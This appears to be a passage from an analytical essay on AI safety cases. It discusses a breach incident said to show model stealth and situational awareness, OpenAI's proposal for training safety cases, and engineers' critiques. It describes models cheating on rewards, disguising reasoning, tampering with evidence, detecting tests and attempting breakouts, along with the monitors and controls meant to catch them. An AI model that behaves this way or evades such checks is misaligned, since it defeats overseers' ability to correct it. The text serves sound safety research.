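The incident also weakened other arguments. Barrett and colleagues think it displayed both stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro supposedly lacked. It is not direct evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they expect developers will no longer be able to argue from inability for the most capable models. The incident also counts against any safety case that starts on the day of release, because the damage occurred while OpenAI was still developing its models. But Barrett and colleagues see the incident more as a failure of security engineering than as a new kind of problem.

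RobotCorp's case has the same weak point. The team assumes that the coding agent cannot alter the computers that run the code checks. None of the 18 entries in the register directly challenges this assumption. After July, the assumption should probably have its own high-severity entry.

OpenAI at first did much as RobotCorp had, postponing the decision and looking for more evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the model's behaviour.

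OpenAI also changed its systems. By November it had disconnected its frontier training computers from the internet and was regularly having its strongest models try to break out so that engineers could find the gaps. It also monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools. In August it was aiming for an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, which is a long time for a program that can send thousands of requests a minute. RobotCorp's defeater about the speed of oversight applies here too.

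### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

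Each safeguard in the proposal answers a recognisable doubt. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes most of them. Training may reward a model for cheating, so people and AI agents should check the training tasks, and the scoring should penalise exploits. A model may learn to disguise its reasoning, so the automated graders should not see that reasoning. It may tamper with the evidence, so developers should store records of its actions where nobody can overwrite them. If a serious alert goes unanswered, the run should stop automatically.

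A model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI wants developers to measure how often this happens and to set a level at which they stop. METR had complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous aims. A bad result is harder to explain away if the limit was set in advance.

The proposal also covers who accepts the remaining risk. It says several senior people, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders responsible for the run should answer for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. This is clearer than anything in Google DeepMind's case. But if nobody uses the veto, there is no record of what the reviewers thought, and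 each may assume that another has read the difficult part. The same could have happened with the Nimrod safety case, which three organisations signed off. It would be better if each leader also had to state in writing which doubts they accept and why.

In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject.

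In the newest proposal, OpenAI's leaders want every AI company to prove that its safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed threshold of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a threshold would be a useful trigger for reopening old decisions, but it has defeaters that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges. Perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and they miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI has not settled who would enforce the thresholds.

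### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare published work on AI safety cases with established practice in safety engineering. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this track record applies to a set of methods, so researchers who use the name without the methods cannot claim it.

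Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late, with a finished model, and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. In aviation, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of the design and maintain it until the aircraft leaves service. An engine is safe because of hundreds of decisions along the way, and firing a bird into it is only one test near the end. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to include evidence from earlier stages, such as a decision to change the training so that a model learns less about chemical or biological weapons.

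A neural network's abilities emerge from training instead of being designed part by part like an engine, which limits how much a safety case can explain. The developer can still record what it chose to train on, which risks it considered at the time and what it rejected. The Hugging Face incident also supports the complaint, since a safety case about release would have come too late.

OpenAI's proposal is a partial answer because it deals with training, but it leaves out deployment. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages. A doubt can easily go unaddressed if the people writing each case assume that the other covers it. RobotCorp has this problem with the three quarters of its allowance that it left to other safety cases.

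One published example has a more basic fault: the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues also find it more plausible that a company's safety culture matters more for more capable systems, because people who cannot see inside a powerful system depend more on the organisation around it. Other researchers have suggested that safety culture matters mainly for less capable systems.

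They are less convincing when they dismiss "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. One of their reasons is that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, but the ministry was considering them as a replacement for safety cases. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used counter-cases alongside it and learned something from them.

A safety case without a proper risk assessment behind it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

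### Whether such cases can support decisions yet

The evidence is thin. RobotCorp has no test results for its new controls, and Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 people for an important claim. Capabilities also change faster than the documentation. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

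A weak safety case could even do harm. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A figure like 1 in 10,000, for example, looks calculated, and only readers who reach the sixteenth entry in the register will learn that it wasn't.

But companies will make these decisions whether or not they have a good safety case. If Anthropic had published only the words "very low but not negligible", METR would have had little to argue with. Because Anthropic gave its reasons, METR could identify the claim it doubted most, and Anthropic could correct some of the others. RobotCorp's head of product development can likewise see from the register that three of the six doubts likely to remain are severe, and that money will not resolve one of them.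 An unexplained judgement by the same experts would not have revealed this.

The support a decision needs also depends on the decision. Approving a release requires an answer to every serious doubt, while one that remains open can be enough to justify waiting. An immature safety case can therefore support a delay, a restriction or further testing long before it can support a release. If the case for a new model has a dozen open defeaters, these are probably the only decisions the case can support.

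Delay hurts the developer first, though. OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. If each company published its open doubts and its reasons for accepting them, competitors could at least check whether its standards were comparable to their own.
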